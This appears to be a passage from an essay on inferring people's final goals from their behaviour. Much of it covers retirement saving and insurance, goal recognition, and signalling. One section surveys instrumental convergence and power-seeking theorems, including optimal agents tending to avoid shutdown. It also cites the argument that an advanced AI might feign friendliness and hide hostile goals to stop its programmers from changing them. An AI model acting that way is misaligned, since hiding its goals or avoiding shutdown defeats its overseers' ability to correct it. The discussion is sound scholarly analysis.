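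Restraint is a less reliable sign that a goal is instrumental than the cake example suggests. The contrast in that example is sharp only because the baker has a single final goal. Most people have several, and someone who baked purely for pleasure would still rather not burn down his kitchen. His care shows only that he wants something besides the cake, which may still be a final goal. People can also be ruthless in pursuing a means when the damage falls on things they don't need. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their chef might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city.

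An observer learns more from what someone protects than from whether she shows restraint. Suppose Helen and Ruth are each offered an extra 200 dollars a month to give up a permanent job for a series of short contracts, and neither doubts that the work will last. Mortgage lenders in their town insist on a permanent job. If Helen turns down the money and Ruth takes it, the observer learns something about both of them, and Helen's refusal suggests that she wants a house in particular.

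## Why people keep their savings

Many retired people leave much of their savings unspent, even though they have mostly stopped earning and an economist might expect them to live off the money until little is left. Economists have used detailed records of people's wealth, income and health to try to find out why. Their work is the fullest real-world attempt to infer final goals from what people do with money.

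The puzzle arises from the life-cycle model, in which people save while they work so they can spend in retirement. In its simplest version, they care only about their own spending, so someone who knew when she would die would plan to die with nothing. Someone who didn't know could buy an annuity, which pays an income for life in exchange for a lump sum.

*Why do the Elderly Save?* (De Nardi, French and Jones, 2009) follows the wealth of single retired Americans from 1996 to 2006. Among those who were about 74 at the start and in the top fifth by income, median wealth was $170,000. Ten years later, the median among those still alive was $190,000.

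People seem to keep more of their savings in old age than they really do, because poorer people tend to die sooner and drop out of the figures. Median savings were $60,000 among everyone at 74 and $44,000 among those still alive at 84, a fall of $16,000. But the survivors had started with a median of $84,000, so their median fell by $40,000. Even so, at 84 they still had about half of what they had at 74.

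The very rich keep even more of their savings. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, found no noticeable decline in wealth after 65 among the richest 1 percent of US households. If pensions and homes are counted as annuities, the average household over 65 had about 55 percent of its wealth in annuities, compared with only 10 percent for the richest 1 percent.

### Three motives in one equation

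Ruth, who likes having money, retires with 300 thousand dollars, and so do Agnes and Walter. Agnes worries about paying for care, and Walter wants to leave money to his daughter. Each spends an amount c on ordinary living and keeps the rest, s, to maximize

ln c + k ln s

where k measures how much the money they keep matters to them.

| | Reason for keeping money | Where k comes from |
|---|---|---|
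| Agnes | She may need care | A 1/4 chance of needing it, when money would matter twice as much: 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Walter | His daughter will inherit it | He gives her spending half the weight of his own: 0.5 |
| Ruth | She likes having it | Having money matters half as much to her as spending it: 0.5 |

All three spend 200 thousand and keep 100 thousand. Each would still keep a third if they had more or less wealth, so watching them get richer wouldn't help an observer either.

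In reality the rich keep a larger share than other people. Carroll reproduces this with a different formula, in which spending c has a utility of −1/c and keeping s has a utility of ln(s + 1). The marginal utilities are then 1/c² and 1/(s + 1), so the pleasure of spending more fades faster than the pleasure of having more. If one unit is 100 thousand dollars, the formula gives these results:

| Wealth | Spends | Share kept |
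|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 100 thousand | 0% |
| 500 thousand | 200 thousand | 60% |
| 1.9 million | 400 thousand | 79% |
| 10.9 million | 1 million | 91% |

Carroll proposed the formula for people who value wealth for itself, but he notes that it could also describe people who value what they leave behind. The amount someone keeps and the way it grows with her wealth are therefore poor evidence of which motive she has.

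### A dollar with two purposes

Most people probably have more than one of these motives. Suppose Edith wants $100,000 in reserve in case she needs care and, if she never needs it, would like her son to inherit at least $80,000. She keeps $100,000. If she stopped worrying about care, she would keep $80,000, and if she fell out with her son, she would still keep $100,000. She would keep at least $80,000 if she lost either motive, so it makes little sense to attribute that money to just one of them.

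In *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2002) argue that most savings are like Edith's, and that this is why economists had disagreed for decades about how much American wealth was meant for heirs. Their model divides adult life into two periods, from 30 to 60 and from 60 to 90. A household has an 18 percent chance of dying before it can spend anything in the second period. If it survives, its income may be 25 percent above or below average, and it has a one in five chance of medical bills equal to 13 percent of its income. The researchers chose a bequest motive strong enough to produce, on its own, bequests of six times annual earnings.

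| What the household takes into account | Saving rate when young | Saving rate when old |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain lifespan | 10.0% | −11.3% |
| Also uncertain income and medical bills | 14.0% | −3.6% |
| Also a wish to leave money to heirs | 15.2% | 0.6% |

The wish to leave money adds only 1.2 percentage points to young households' saving, although they care a good deal about their heirs. They save mainly in case things go badly, and if things go well, which is more likely, their heirs get the money. The order of the rows also affects how much saving is attributed to each motive. If we add Edith's motives one at a time, concern for her son accounts for $80,000 when we add it first and nothing when we add it second.

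In a 1998 survey, close to half of US households said leaving an inheritance was important to them. But when asked for up to five reasons for saving, only 8 percent of all households and 12 percent of retired ones mentioned their children or estate. The model can also explain this difference, since both answers make sense if people care about their heirs but would save nearly as much without them.

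This is a problem for an observer trying to identify a goal by breaking the link between the means and the end. A 100 percent inheritance tax, for example, would stop people from leaving their savings to their heirs. Dynan and colleagues predict that nearly everyone except the very wealthy would keep saving almost as much as before, so the observer might wrongly conclude that these people had never cared about their heirs.

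Dynan and colleagues say that it isn't useful, or even possible, to divide people's wealth in advance into a part for themselves and a part for their heirs. That seems right about dollars, but it doesn't rule out measuring the motives. There is a fact about what Edith would do if she had no son, or no fear of needing care, even if we can't tell from her bank balance.

### Saving for medical bills

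Researchers can't randomly assign people children or strokes, so economists build models of how people with different motives would behave and see which model best fits the records. De Nardi and colleagues used this method to study 3,259 single retired people, all aged 70 or over in 1994. They started with a guess about how cautious and patient people are and how much they value bequests. Then they simulated many lives with those preferences and realistic illnesses, compared the simulated wealth with the real wealth of each age and income group, and adjusted the guess until the two were as close as possible.

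Medical bills are a major reason older people keep their savings. A 95-year-old in the bottom fifth by income can expect to pay $1,700 a year out of pocket, and one in the top fifth $15,800. In the model, median wealth in the top fifth falls from $170,000 at age 74 to $130,000 at 84. Without medical bills, it would fall to $60,000 by 84.

"Fear" may be the wrong word for this motive, because the people in De Nardi and colleagues' model save mostly for the large medical bills they expect in very old age. When the researchers removed the uncertainty about these bills but kept the average the same, median wealth hardly changed. The uncertainty may matter less because the government helps pay ruinous bills, chiefly through Medicaid, the public program that covers care for Americans with little money.

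The wish to leave money to heirs was much harder to detect. The best estimate was that people begin to value bequests only when they can afford to spend about $36,000 a year, and then leave 88 cents of every further dollar. But this estimate was very imprecise, and the model fitted people's wealth about as well without a bequest motive. Both versions predicted even the wealth people had shortly before they died about equally well, so people who die with money in the bank may simply not have needed it yet.

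De Nardi and colleagues don't take this as evidence against bequest motives in general. Median wealth in their sample never exceeded $200,000, even in the top fifth by income, so they had few very rich people to study. Many people in the sample were also widowed, and some of the couple's money may already have gone to the children.

### The insurance people turn down

An observer can learn more by combining wealth records with data on who buys long-term care insurance. More than half of Americans aged 50 will live in a nursing home at some point, and in 2010 a year in a private room cost about $84,000 on average. Yet only about 10 percent of people aged 65 and over have insurance that covers such costs. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, used this low rate of coverage to separate the wish to leave money from the fear of needing care.

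Suppose an insurer offers Agnes a policy that pays $100,000 if she needs care. She has a one in four chance of needing it, so the policy pays out $25,000 on average. American insurers pay out about 82 cents for each dollar of premium, so the policy would cost about $30,000. If Agnes buys it, she can spend $270,000 on ordinary living instead of $200,000 and still have $100,000 for care. If she turns it down, she is probably keeping her money for some reason other than care.

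Edith has less reason to buy the policy. If both women die without needing care, Agnes's reserve has done nothing for her, but Edith's goes to her son. So caution leads people to save and insure more, while the wish to leave money leads them to save more but often insure less. Some parents might buy insurance to protect the inheritance, but Lockwood's estimates suggest that most people aren't cautious enough about the size of their bequests for this to be worth the price.

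Lockwood fitted his model to the wealth and insurance of 3,386 single retired people between 1998 and 2008. Of those in their seventies at the start, 5.6 percent had a policy that covered care both at home and in a nursing home. The model with a bequest motive predicts 4.3 percent, and the model without one predicts 15.3 percent. Among the richest quarter, 12.5 percent had a policy, but the model without a bequest motive predicts 49.7 percent. When Lockwood made the model without a bequest motive match the median wealth people kept, it predicted that 40 percent of them would be insured.

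Lockwood also calculates what a typical policy would be worth to a healthy 67-year-old woman with $200,000 in savings and an income of $20,000 a year. If caution alone made her save as much as real retired people do, she would pay up to $97,700 for the right to buy the policy, on top of the premiums. Without the policy, she would leave an average of $103,600 at her death, even though she puts no value on bequests. If she has the bequest motive he estimates, someone would have to pay her about $7,400 to take out the policy.

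Lockwood's results help explain why De Nardi and colleagues found so little sign of a bequest motive. They fitted their model to median wealth, and when Lockwood uses only median wealth, his model fits about as well without a bequest motive as with one. Insurance choices still leave patience and caution hard to tell apart, because each pushes saving and insurance in the same direction. If Lockwood assumes that people are more patient than his main estimate implies, his estimate of how cautious they are falls from 4.5 to 2.0, while the estimated bequest motive changes little.

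The argument depends on why people turn insurance down. Lockwood's model allows for the price, for the Medicaid benefits that insured people give up, and for insurers' refusal to cover people in poor health. But people may also distrust insurers or find the policies badly designed. In *Late-in-Life Risks and the Under-Insurance Puzzle*, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2016) asked people about a better policy and found that more of them wanted one than buy the policies now on sale, so poor products seem to be part of the explanation.

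Even so, people wanted less of the better insurance than a model of their preferences predicted. According to *Long Term Care Insurance, Annuities, and the Under-Insurance*, the shortfall was especially large among people who had given money to their families, which suggests the model left out some of what they wanted to do for their relatives.

Only about 5 percent of retired Americans buy annuities. Lockwood's estimated bequest motive can also account for this, although he didn't use annuity purchases to estimate it. On its own, refusing an annuity is weaker evidence of why someone saves than refusing care insurance, because Walter, Ruth and Agnes might all refuse an annuity. It would leave nothing for Walter's daughter, take away the balance that Ruth enjoys, and leave Agnes without a lump sum for a nursing home.

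### Asking after all

Another way to separate the motives is to ask people what they would do in situations they have never faced. In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007) observe that a strong wish to leave money and a strong wish to be safe explain low spending in retirement equally well. They therefore added "strategic survey questions", which describe a situation in detail and ask people how they would act in it.

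For example, a researcher could ask people to divide $100,000 between two locked funds, one that opens only if they need care and one that opens only when they die. Agnes would put everything in the care fund, and Walter would put everything in the other. Edith would have to split the money, and her split would show how much each purpose matters to her, because each dollar could serve only one.

Ameriks and colleagues concluded from answers to their own questions that strong bequest motives were too common to ignore, although many economists had been leaving them out. *Long-Term Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, a later study by Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues, combined such questions with wealth data from the Vanguard Research Initiative. It allowed money to be worth more or less to people when they need care, and found that the wish to cover their own care costs was an important reason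 for keeping wealth. The two results are compatible, since one person can have both motives, as Edith does, but they differ on what economists had been missing.

The wish to be safe may itself need to be divided into more specific goals. *At Home versus in a Nursing Home* used strategic survey questions and found that an extra dollar is worth significantly more to people who receive care at home than to those in a nursing home. Two people who are equally likely to need care may therefore save different amounts because one expects to receive it at home.

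These researchers set out to infer motives from behaviour, but ended up asking people how they would divide money between the two funds rather than why they save. Someone who can't explain why she saves may still know how she would divide the money, and her answer fits into the same model as a real choice. But a hypothetical answer has no consequences for her, and she may give it to sound generous to her children. She may also be bad at imagining life if she couldn't dress herself.

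### Heirs or wealth itself

Insurance choices can distinguish Agnes from Walter, but they can't distinguish Walter from Ruth, because neither of those two is saving for care or has much use for a policy that pays for it. Lockwood's bequest motive is a wish to have wealth left at death, and someone who enjoys having wealth until they die could make many of the same choices.

If rich parents save for their children, Carroll reasoned, rich people without children should spend more freely in old age. In surveys from 1992 and 1995, however, 23 percent of wealthy elderly people with children said they had spent more than their income in the past year, while essentially none of those without children did. Tax records of Americans who died in 1982 and owed estate tax show that those without children had, on average, almost exactly as much wealth as those with children. In the 1992 survey, only 4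 percent of the richest households listed leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving.

Carroll concluded that the very rich either value wealth for itself or get something from owning it, such as power or status. When he made the people in a life-cycle model much more patient, they still accumulated far less than the richest 1 percent really do.

Carroll's evidence counts against the idea that rich people save only for their children, but it doesn't show that they love wealth for itself. Their failure to mention heirs is weaker evidence if, as Dynan and colleagues argue, people who care about their heirs may not list them as a reason for saving. People without children may also be saving for nieces, friends or charities. In the data Lockwood used, more than half of people without children said leaving an inheritance was at least somewhat important. Carroll also points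 out that some of what parents "spend" may be gifts to their children.

Even if he is right, several goals remain possible. Someone may accumulate money because it shows how well she does her job, because it gives her power over a company, or because she plans to endow a university. Carroll argues that these goals all lead to practically the same saving behaviour as a love of wealth. The difference hardly matters for forecasting how much the rich will save, but it matters a great deal for inferring their final goals, because someone who plans to endow a university wants the money for something else, just as Helen does.

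Gifts might help distinguish people's motives for saving where insurance doesn't. Kaplow's *Utility from Accumulation* argues that people who enjoyed simply having wealth would give less during their lives and leave more when they died. A review in Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, mentions his example of people who leave money to charity in their wills, although giving it earlier would have reduced their income tax and let them enjoy the result.

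But someone who gives money away can't use it for care later. To tell Walter from Ruth, an observer would have to see what each does when they no longer need to save for care. If insurance covered all their care for life, Walter could give his daughter the 100 thousand dollars now, while she still has a mortgage to pay, and Ruth would keep hers. Even then, Walter might keep the money because he thinks his daughter will visit more often while she is waiting for it. Caplin and colleagues (2018) report that there is very little evidence on how much people give during their lives and how much they leave at death, let alone why.

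## Goals that call for the same means, and agents who hide their goals

Agnes and Walter kept the same amount of money for different purposes, because money can pay for either a nurse or a daughter's house. The more purposes a means serves, the less an observer learns about someone's final goal from seeing them pursue it. An agent who wants to keep a goal private can stick to means that people with other goals also use.

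### Common means and specific ones

Suppose an observer thinks Anton is equally likely to want to buy a house, emigrate, start a firm or have more time with his friends. Someone with any of the first three goals would save a third of his salary with probability 0.9. For someone who wanted more time with friends, the probability would be 0.1, because he would rather work fewer hours. Anton saves a third of his salary and later buys foreign currency, which a would-be emigrant does with probability 0.6 and anyone else with probability 0.05.

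| Anton's goal | At first | After he saves | After he also buys currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A house | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Emigration | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| A firm | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Time with friends | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Saving almost rules out one goal but leaves the other three equally likely, however long it continues. Buying currency points to emigration, because someone who wants to emigrate is twelve times as likely to do it as someone with any of the other goals. An observer who had seen only the currency purchase would have put the probability that the goal was emigration at 0.80.

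The observer would have learned more if Anton had not saved, because the probability that he wanted time with friends would then have risen to 0.75. When a means is useful for most goals, an observer learns more from seeing an agent do without it than from seeing the agent use it.

The details of someone's saving can also help. Suppose Anton is saving money and would need 15,000 dollars to emigrate, 40,000 to start a firm and 60,000 for a deposit on a house. If his balance passes 25,000 and he hasn't bought any foreign currency, he probably isn't planning to emigrate. If he stops a little above 40,000, he may be about to start a firm, whereas Ruth, who likes having money, would have no reason to stop there. If he began saving the month after the government announced grants for first-time buyers, an observer might suspect that he wanted a house.

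### Instrumental convergence

Researchers who try to predict what advanced AI systems will do have studied means that serve many goals. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes three hypothetical AI systems. One wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, another wants to fill the universe with diamonds, and the third wants to keep its reward button pressed. All three would benefit from building factories, which could make computers, diamonds or walls to protect the button.

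*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear unless someone deliberately counteracted them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalizes this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom adds better technology and greater intelligence to Omohundro's examples.

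Many agents can pursue the same thing without wanting it for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes someone who reasons that everyone on an airplane must enjoy buying plane tickets, since nobody gets on board without one. The passengers bought tickets only because they wanted to go somewhere. Similarly, nearly everyone pursues money, but that is no evidence that nearly everyone values it for its own sake.

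A means also has to be better than the alternatives, not merely better than doing nothing. In Arbital's example, you could get to San Francisco by paying one person 20,000 dollars for a ticket, but you would do better to pay someone else 400. A second job would help Anton buy a house, but if he wants to start a firm, he may need his evenings to plan it. Bostrom likewise acknowledges that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to use them or faces strong competitors.

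### Counting the goals that favor a means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the convergence thesis for reinforcement learning. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and mention money as an example. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the value of the state to an agent who chooses as well as possible, and E is an average over many reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

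Suppose an emigrant can get a permit to settle in Porto or a permit to settle in any one of three other towns. If we draw each town's reward at random between 0 and 1, the Porto permit has a power of 1/2, the average value of one draw. The other permit has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three draws.

The theorems also hold without random rewards. Any four rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four towns in 24 ways. Porto gets the 10 in 6 of them, so the flexible permit is the better choice in the other 18.

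The general proof starts with any assignment under which the Porto permit is better and swaps Porto's reward with that of one of the other towns, which makes the flexible permit better. Each assignment that favors the Porto permit can therefore be paired with one that favors the flexible permit, so the flexible permit is better in at least half of the assignments where the two differ. Turner and colleagues extend this argument, under some further conditions, to any choice where the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. They also show that, for agents who care only about their long-run average reward, most assignments favor ending up in the larger of two similar sets of final situations. Shutdown is usually a single final situation, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, although few of them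 resemble the game's actual score.

The theorems cover only agents who choose optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a later work from 2022, drops the optimality requirement and covers any "retargetable" decision-maker, roughly one whose choices someone can redirect towards other outcomes by changing a setting such as its reward function.

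A more serious objection is that "most" here means most assignments of rewards, with each counted equally. If most of the emigrants have family in Porto, most of them will want the Porto permit, even though it is the better permit under only a minority of assignments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that AI designers usually try to choose a good reward function rather than an arbitrary one. The count also depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. If we treated ten neighborhoods of Porto as separate places to settle, the Porto permit would offer ten options against three and be better in 10 out of 13 cases.

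The state with the most power is not always the one that most goals favor. Power is an average over goals, so a state can have high power because it is extremely useful for a few goals, even if most agents would do better elsewhere. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorems therefore help explain why agents with different goals so often want the same things, but the observer still has to estimate the 0.9 in Anton's case.

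### Predicting the means without the end

When many goals call for the same means, an agent's goals are hard to infer but its conduct is easier to predict. After Anton has saved a third of his salary, the observer gives no goal a probability above 0.32. Yet if the same figures apply next month, the observer can be about 87 percent sure that Anton will save a third again. Bostrom thought this could let us predict some of what a highly intelligent AI system would do even if we knew virtually nothing about its final goals. He warned that such predictions cover which means an agent will seek, not the particular steps it will take to get them.

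Convergence can help an observer work out whether there is a goal at all. An example on Arbital describes explorers on a distant planet who find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can't tell whether it makes cars or computers, but they conclude that someone built it for a purpose, because many different projects need an efficient way to carry energy.

### Reading a goal from a path

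People usually judge goals from a series of actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter, in which case the mailbox was only a stop on the way to her next goal.

To study how people choose between such explanations, the researchers showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway for viewers to rate how likely each goal was. A wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the way. When the dot went round a solid wall, viewers thought A and B about equally likely. When the dot went round despite a gap, they thought A nearly twice as likely as B, because the quickest way to B would have been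 through the gap. An observer can thus learn about someone's goal from a means they pass up, as long as it was available.

Baker and colleagues call this reasoning inverse planning. In their models, the dot tries to reach its goal efficiently but sometimes makes mistakes, as in Boltzmann rationality. The models use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the path. One model allows a single fixed goal, another allows the goal to change, and a third allows a subgoal on the way to a fixed final goal. A simple rule of thumb, included for comparison, uses only the dot's latest move. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer part of the path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgments.

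| Model | Judging during the path | Looking back |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Subgoal before a fixed goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals did best in both experiments, but in the first the rule of thumb did nearly as well. The two differed mainly in a few trials where the latest move was ambiguous and viewers used the earlier part of the path. The model with one fixed goal had to treat every detour as a mistake, so it fitted people's judgments best when it assumed that the dot made mistakes very often.

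The weak result for subgoals doesn't show that people ignore them, because the mazes contained only walls and the three goals, with nothing like a mailbox for the dot to visit on the way. Baker and colleagues say that subgoals surely matter in some settings, and they certainly matter when people save money. If Anton saves for three years and then spends everything on a workshop, an observer has to decide whether he gave up on buying a house or was saving for the workshop all along.

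### How long a goal can stay hidden

In an airport, passengers for domestic and international flights may walk the same way before they part. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how long the passengers can share a route, and how to change the building so that they part sooner. In their example, two gates lie ahead of the entrance, one to the left and one to the right, each six steps away by the shortest route. A passenger can walk straight for four steps before having to turn, so security staff may have to wait four steps to learn which gate she wants.

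They call this number the worst-case distinctiveness of the airport. A sequence of actions is non-distinctive if it begins a shortest path to at least two goals, and worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest such sequence. It can't exceed the length of the shortest path to the second most distant goal. Anton needs 40 months to save for a firm and 60 to save for a house, so someone who saw only his balance might need 40 months to tell these goals apart.

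A single barrier at the entrance reduces the airport's worst-case distinctiveness from four to zero. It stops passengers from walking straight ahead, so they have to turn left or right at once, but both gates are still six steps away. Keren and colleagues accept only changes that don't lengthen the shortest path to any goal. Among those that reveal goals soonest, they prefer the one that blocks the fewest actions.

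The longest shared path can be found by imagining two agents who start together and head for different goals. Each step they take together counts as slightly less than a full step, so they stay together as long as they can. The reduction must be so small that neither agent would take a longer route to get it. In the airport example, a reduction of less than a sixth of a step is small enough.

The methods were tested on 710 planning problems, including moving through grids, delivering goods and stacking blocks. The better method for redesigning the environment found an improvement in 47 percent of one kind of problem but only 9 percent of another. In many of the problems where it found none, there may be no way to block actions so that agents reveal their goals sooner without making some goal harder to reach.

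A bank could do something similar by replacing its general savings account with separate accounts for houses, firms and emigration, all with the same interest rate. Anton's first deposit would then reveal his goal, if he had already chosen one. If he hadn't, he would lose the chance to save first and decide later, which is one of the main attractions of money. The airport model leaves out this drawback because every passenger already knows which gate she wants.

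The original model also assumes that agents always take a shortest path, that each action has only one possible result, and that the observer sees everything. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers cases where the observer misses some steps, and proposes placing sensors where they help most. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) covers agents who take a longer path than necessary, by mistake or on purpose. A passenger who wants to hide her destination from the staff can walk straight ahead for four steps without lengthening her route. After that, she can keep it hidden only by walking further than she needs to.

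### When the agent knows someone is watching

Suppose Anton works at the bank where he keeps his account, and his manager, Elena, decides whom to promote. Forty percent of her staff plan to emigrate. Promoting someone who stays is worth 1 to her, and promoting someone who leaves is worth −1 because the training is wasted. A promotion is worth 3 to anyone who gets it. Buying foreign currency now rather than later is worth 1 to would-be emigrants and −1 to anyone else.

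While Elena ignores the accounts, only the would-be emigrants buy foreign currency, so she could tell from the accounts exactly who plans to leave. Now suppose she starts checking them, and the staff find out that she won't promote anyone who holds foreign currency. A would-be emigrant would gain 1 by buying it but lose a promotion worth 3, so nobody buys. All the accounts now look alike, and Elena again has to give each person a 40 percent chance of leaving. Promoting them is still worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to her on average, so she promotes everyone, including the would-be emigrants, whose plans stay hidden. If she trusted the old pattern, she would wrongly conclude that nobody was leaving.

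If 60 percent of the staff plan to emigrate, they can't all hide successfully. If they all hid, everyone's accounts would look alike and Elena would lose by promoting people, so she would promote nobody and hiding would be pointless. But if they all stopped hiding, she would promote everyone without currency, and a would-be emigrant would again gain by hiding. The game is stable only when two thirds of them hide and Elena promotes one in three of the people without currency. The hidden emigrants then make up 40 percent of the staff, as do the people who are staying, so Elena is indifferent about promoting someone without currency. Hiding gives a would-be emigrant a one in three chance of a promotion worth 3, so its expected value is 1, the same as buying currency.

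The accounts become informative again if would-be emigrants lose enough by hiding their goal. If the exchange rate were so good that buying now was worth 4, they would buy currency and give up the promotion. Elena could also learn more by checking accounts in secret, but only until someone noticed. All this depends on what she and her staff believe about each other.

Hiding one's goals can be a means to many different goals. Arbital argues that an advanced AI system would by default try to stop its programmers from changing its goals, and might therefore pretend to be friendly and hide any hostile thoughts. If systems with many different goals would all act friendly while their programmers could still change them, that behavior would be as weak a sign of their goals as saving is of Anton's.

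### Spending in order to be seen

People may also go out of their way to reveal their goals. With 60 percent of the staff planning to leave, those who are staying have a reason to prove it to Elena. Suppose anyone on the staff can sign a five-year lease on a flat, losing flexibility worth 1 to someone who is staying and 4 to a would-be emigrant. If Elena promotes only people who sign, those who are staying will sign, because the promotion is worth 3 to them. The would-be emigrants won't, so they may as well buy their currency openly.

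Economists call such an action a costly signal. It works because it costs more for people who lack the quality they want to show. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used this reasoning to explain why employers might pay educated workers more even if their education taught them nothing useful, provided that able workers found it easier to get. An outsider who knew nothing about Elena might think her staff signed their leases because they liked their flats, when they would have preferred to rent by the month.

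People also spend money to signal their wealth to others, which the economist Thorstein Veblen named "conspicuous consumption" in 1899. Bostrom suggests that people accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, to gain status, partners, friends and influence. If someone pays 5,000 dollars for a watch, an observer may learn a lot about how much she wants to look rich but little about how much she likes watches. The observer could find out more by offering her the same watch on condition that she never wears it in company. Similarly, people in the experiments on giving seemed to give less when nobody could find out what they gave.

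An agent can even have a reason to adopt a goal because others will see that it has that goal. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners don't trust it to keep its side of the bargain. If they can see its goals, it may do better to start valuing its commitments for their own sake. An observer who later sees it keep a promise at a loss would be right to conclude that keeping promises is one of its final goals, even though it adopted that goal as a means of gaining trust.

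## What the observer must assume about beliefs and rationality

Elena could interpret her staff's accounts only if she knew what they believed about her. Beliefs matter just as much when nobody is hiding anything, because people pursue a means because of what they expect it to bring. Suppose Mira, who values gambles at their average payout, pays $1,000 for a bookkeeping course. She may think it gives her a 50 percent chance of a promotion worth $2,000, or a 10 percent chance of a new career worth $10,000. The course is worth $1,000 to her either way, so the payment doesn't show whether she is hoping for the promotion or the new career.

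An observer could find out whether Mira wants the promotion or the career by changing what she believes about the course. If she reads that 30 percent of students get the result they wanted, and believes this applies to her, the course is worth 600 dollars to her if she wants the promotion and 3,000 if she wants the career. She would ask for a refund only if she wants the promotion. But if she thinks she is cleverer than most students, she may ignore the figure, and the observer will learn nothing about her goal from her staying on the course.

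### Probability times utility

The choices of someone who maximizes expected utility depend only on the products of probability and utility. As Savage saw, an observer can therefore mistake one for the other when a prize is worth more in some circumstances than in others. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) showed that this ambiguity remains even if the person's choices satisfy all the usual axioms. A simplified version of one of the paper's examples, with prizes in dollars and yen, shows the problem.

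Next month a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen. Kenji would pay the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if the rate is 100 as for one that pays a dollar if the rate is 200. If a dollar is worth the same to him at both rates, he must think the rates equally likely. But he would also pay twice as much for a ticket that pays 100 yen if the rate is 100 as for one that pays 100 yen if the rate is 200, because 100 yen is a dollar at the first rate and half a dollar at the second. If 100 yen is instead worth the same to him at both rates, he must think a rate of 100 twice as likely as a rate of 200.

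| What keeps its value for Kenji | Probability of each rate (100, 200) | Utility of a dollar at each rate | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Yen | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 2 | 2/3, 2/3 |

Every product in the second row is larger by the same factor, so Kenji would make the same choices under either row. The observer therefore can't learn which row is right from his choices among tickets in either currency. Knowing whether Kenji plans to retire in Texas or in Osaka would help, but that is the kind of goal the observer is trying to infer.

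### Choices that depend on other people

Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed Preference, Belief, and Game Theory*, argued that choices in games reveal preferences only given the players' beliefs about each other. A player chooses a move but cares about the outcome, which also depends on what the others do.

For example, Nina can end a game by taking 20 dollars for herself and giving 20 to Joel, or she can let Joel divide 100 dollars, either equally or with 90 for himself and 10 for her. She lets him divide the money, and he keeps 90. An observer can't tell from the result alone whether she preferred it to 20 dollars each, because her choice also depended on what she expected Joel to do. She may have wanted the money and trusted him to split it equally. If she cared only about her own money, letting him decide was the better choice as long as she thought the chance of an equal split was above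 25 percent. Or she may have expected him to keep 90 and been glad for him to have it.

An experimenter could offer Nina a direct choice between 20 dollars each and the 10–90 split. This would remove her beliefs about Joel from the problem, but it would also remove Joel's decision. Nina might be happy to give him 90 dollars but resent his taking it, so her preferences outside the game may differ from those within it.

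### Inferring beliefs from known goals

The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe what can go wrong when an observer assumes that people know more than they do. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want one of its side effects. Overestimating someone's options is just as misleading. An observer who wrongly thinks Mira was offered a better job may conclude that she dislikes that kind of work.

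If the observer already knows the agent's goal, he can infer the agent's beliefs instead. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine did this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players knew the goal but often crashed. The researchers assumed that players mostly chose the thruster that would have been best if the game had worked as the players expected. They then used a program to search for the version of the game's physics that made those choices most likely. That version ran more slowly than the real game.

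The program used this version to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the program calculated where the craft would have gone in the slower game and fired whichever thruster would take the real craft closest to that point. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average answer of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.75 without help.

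The program evidently found something true about the players, but they may not have held a false belief. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might understand the real physics but be unable to plan with it. A player who knows how fast the craft falls but thinks too slowly to keep up would also do better in a slower game.

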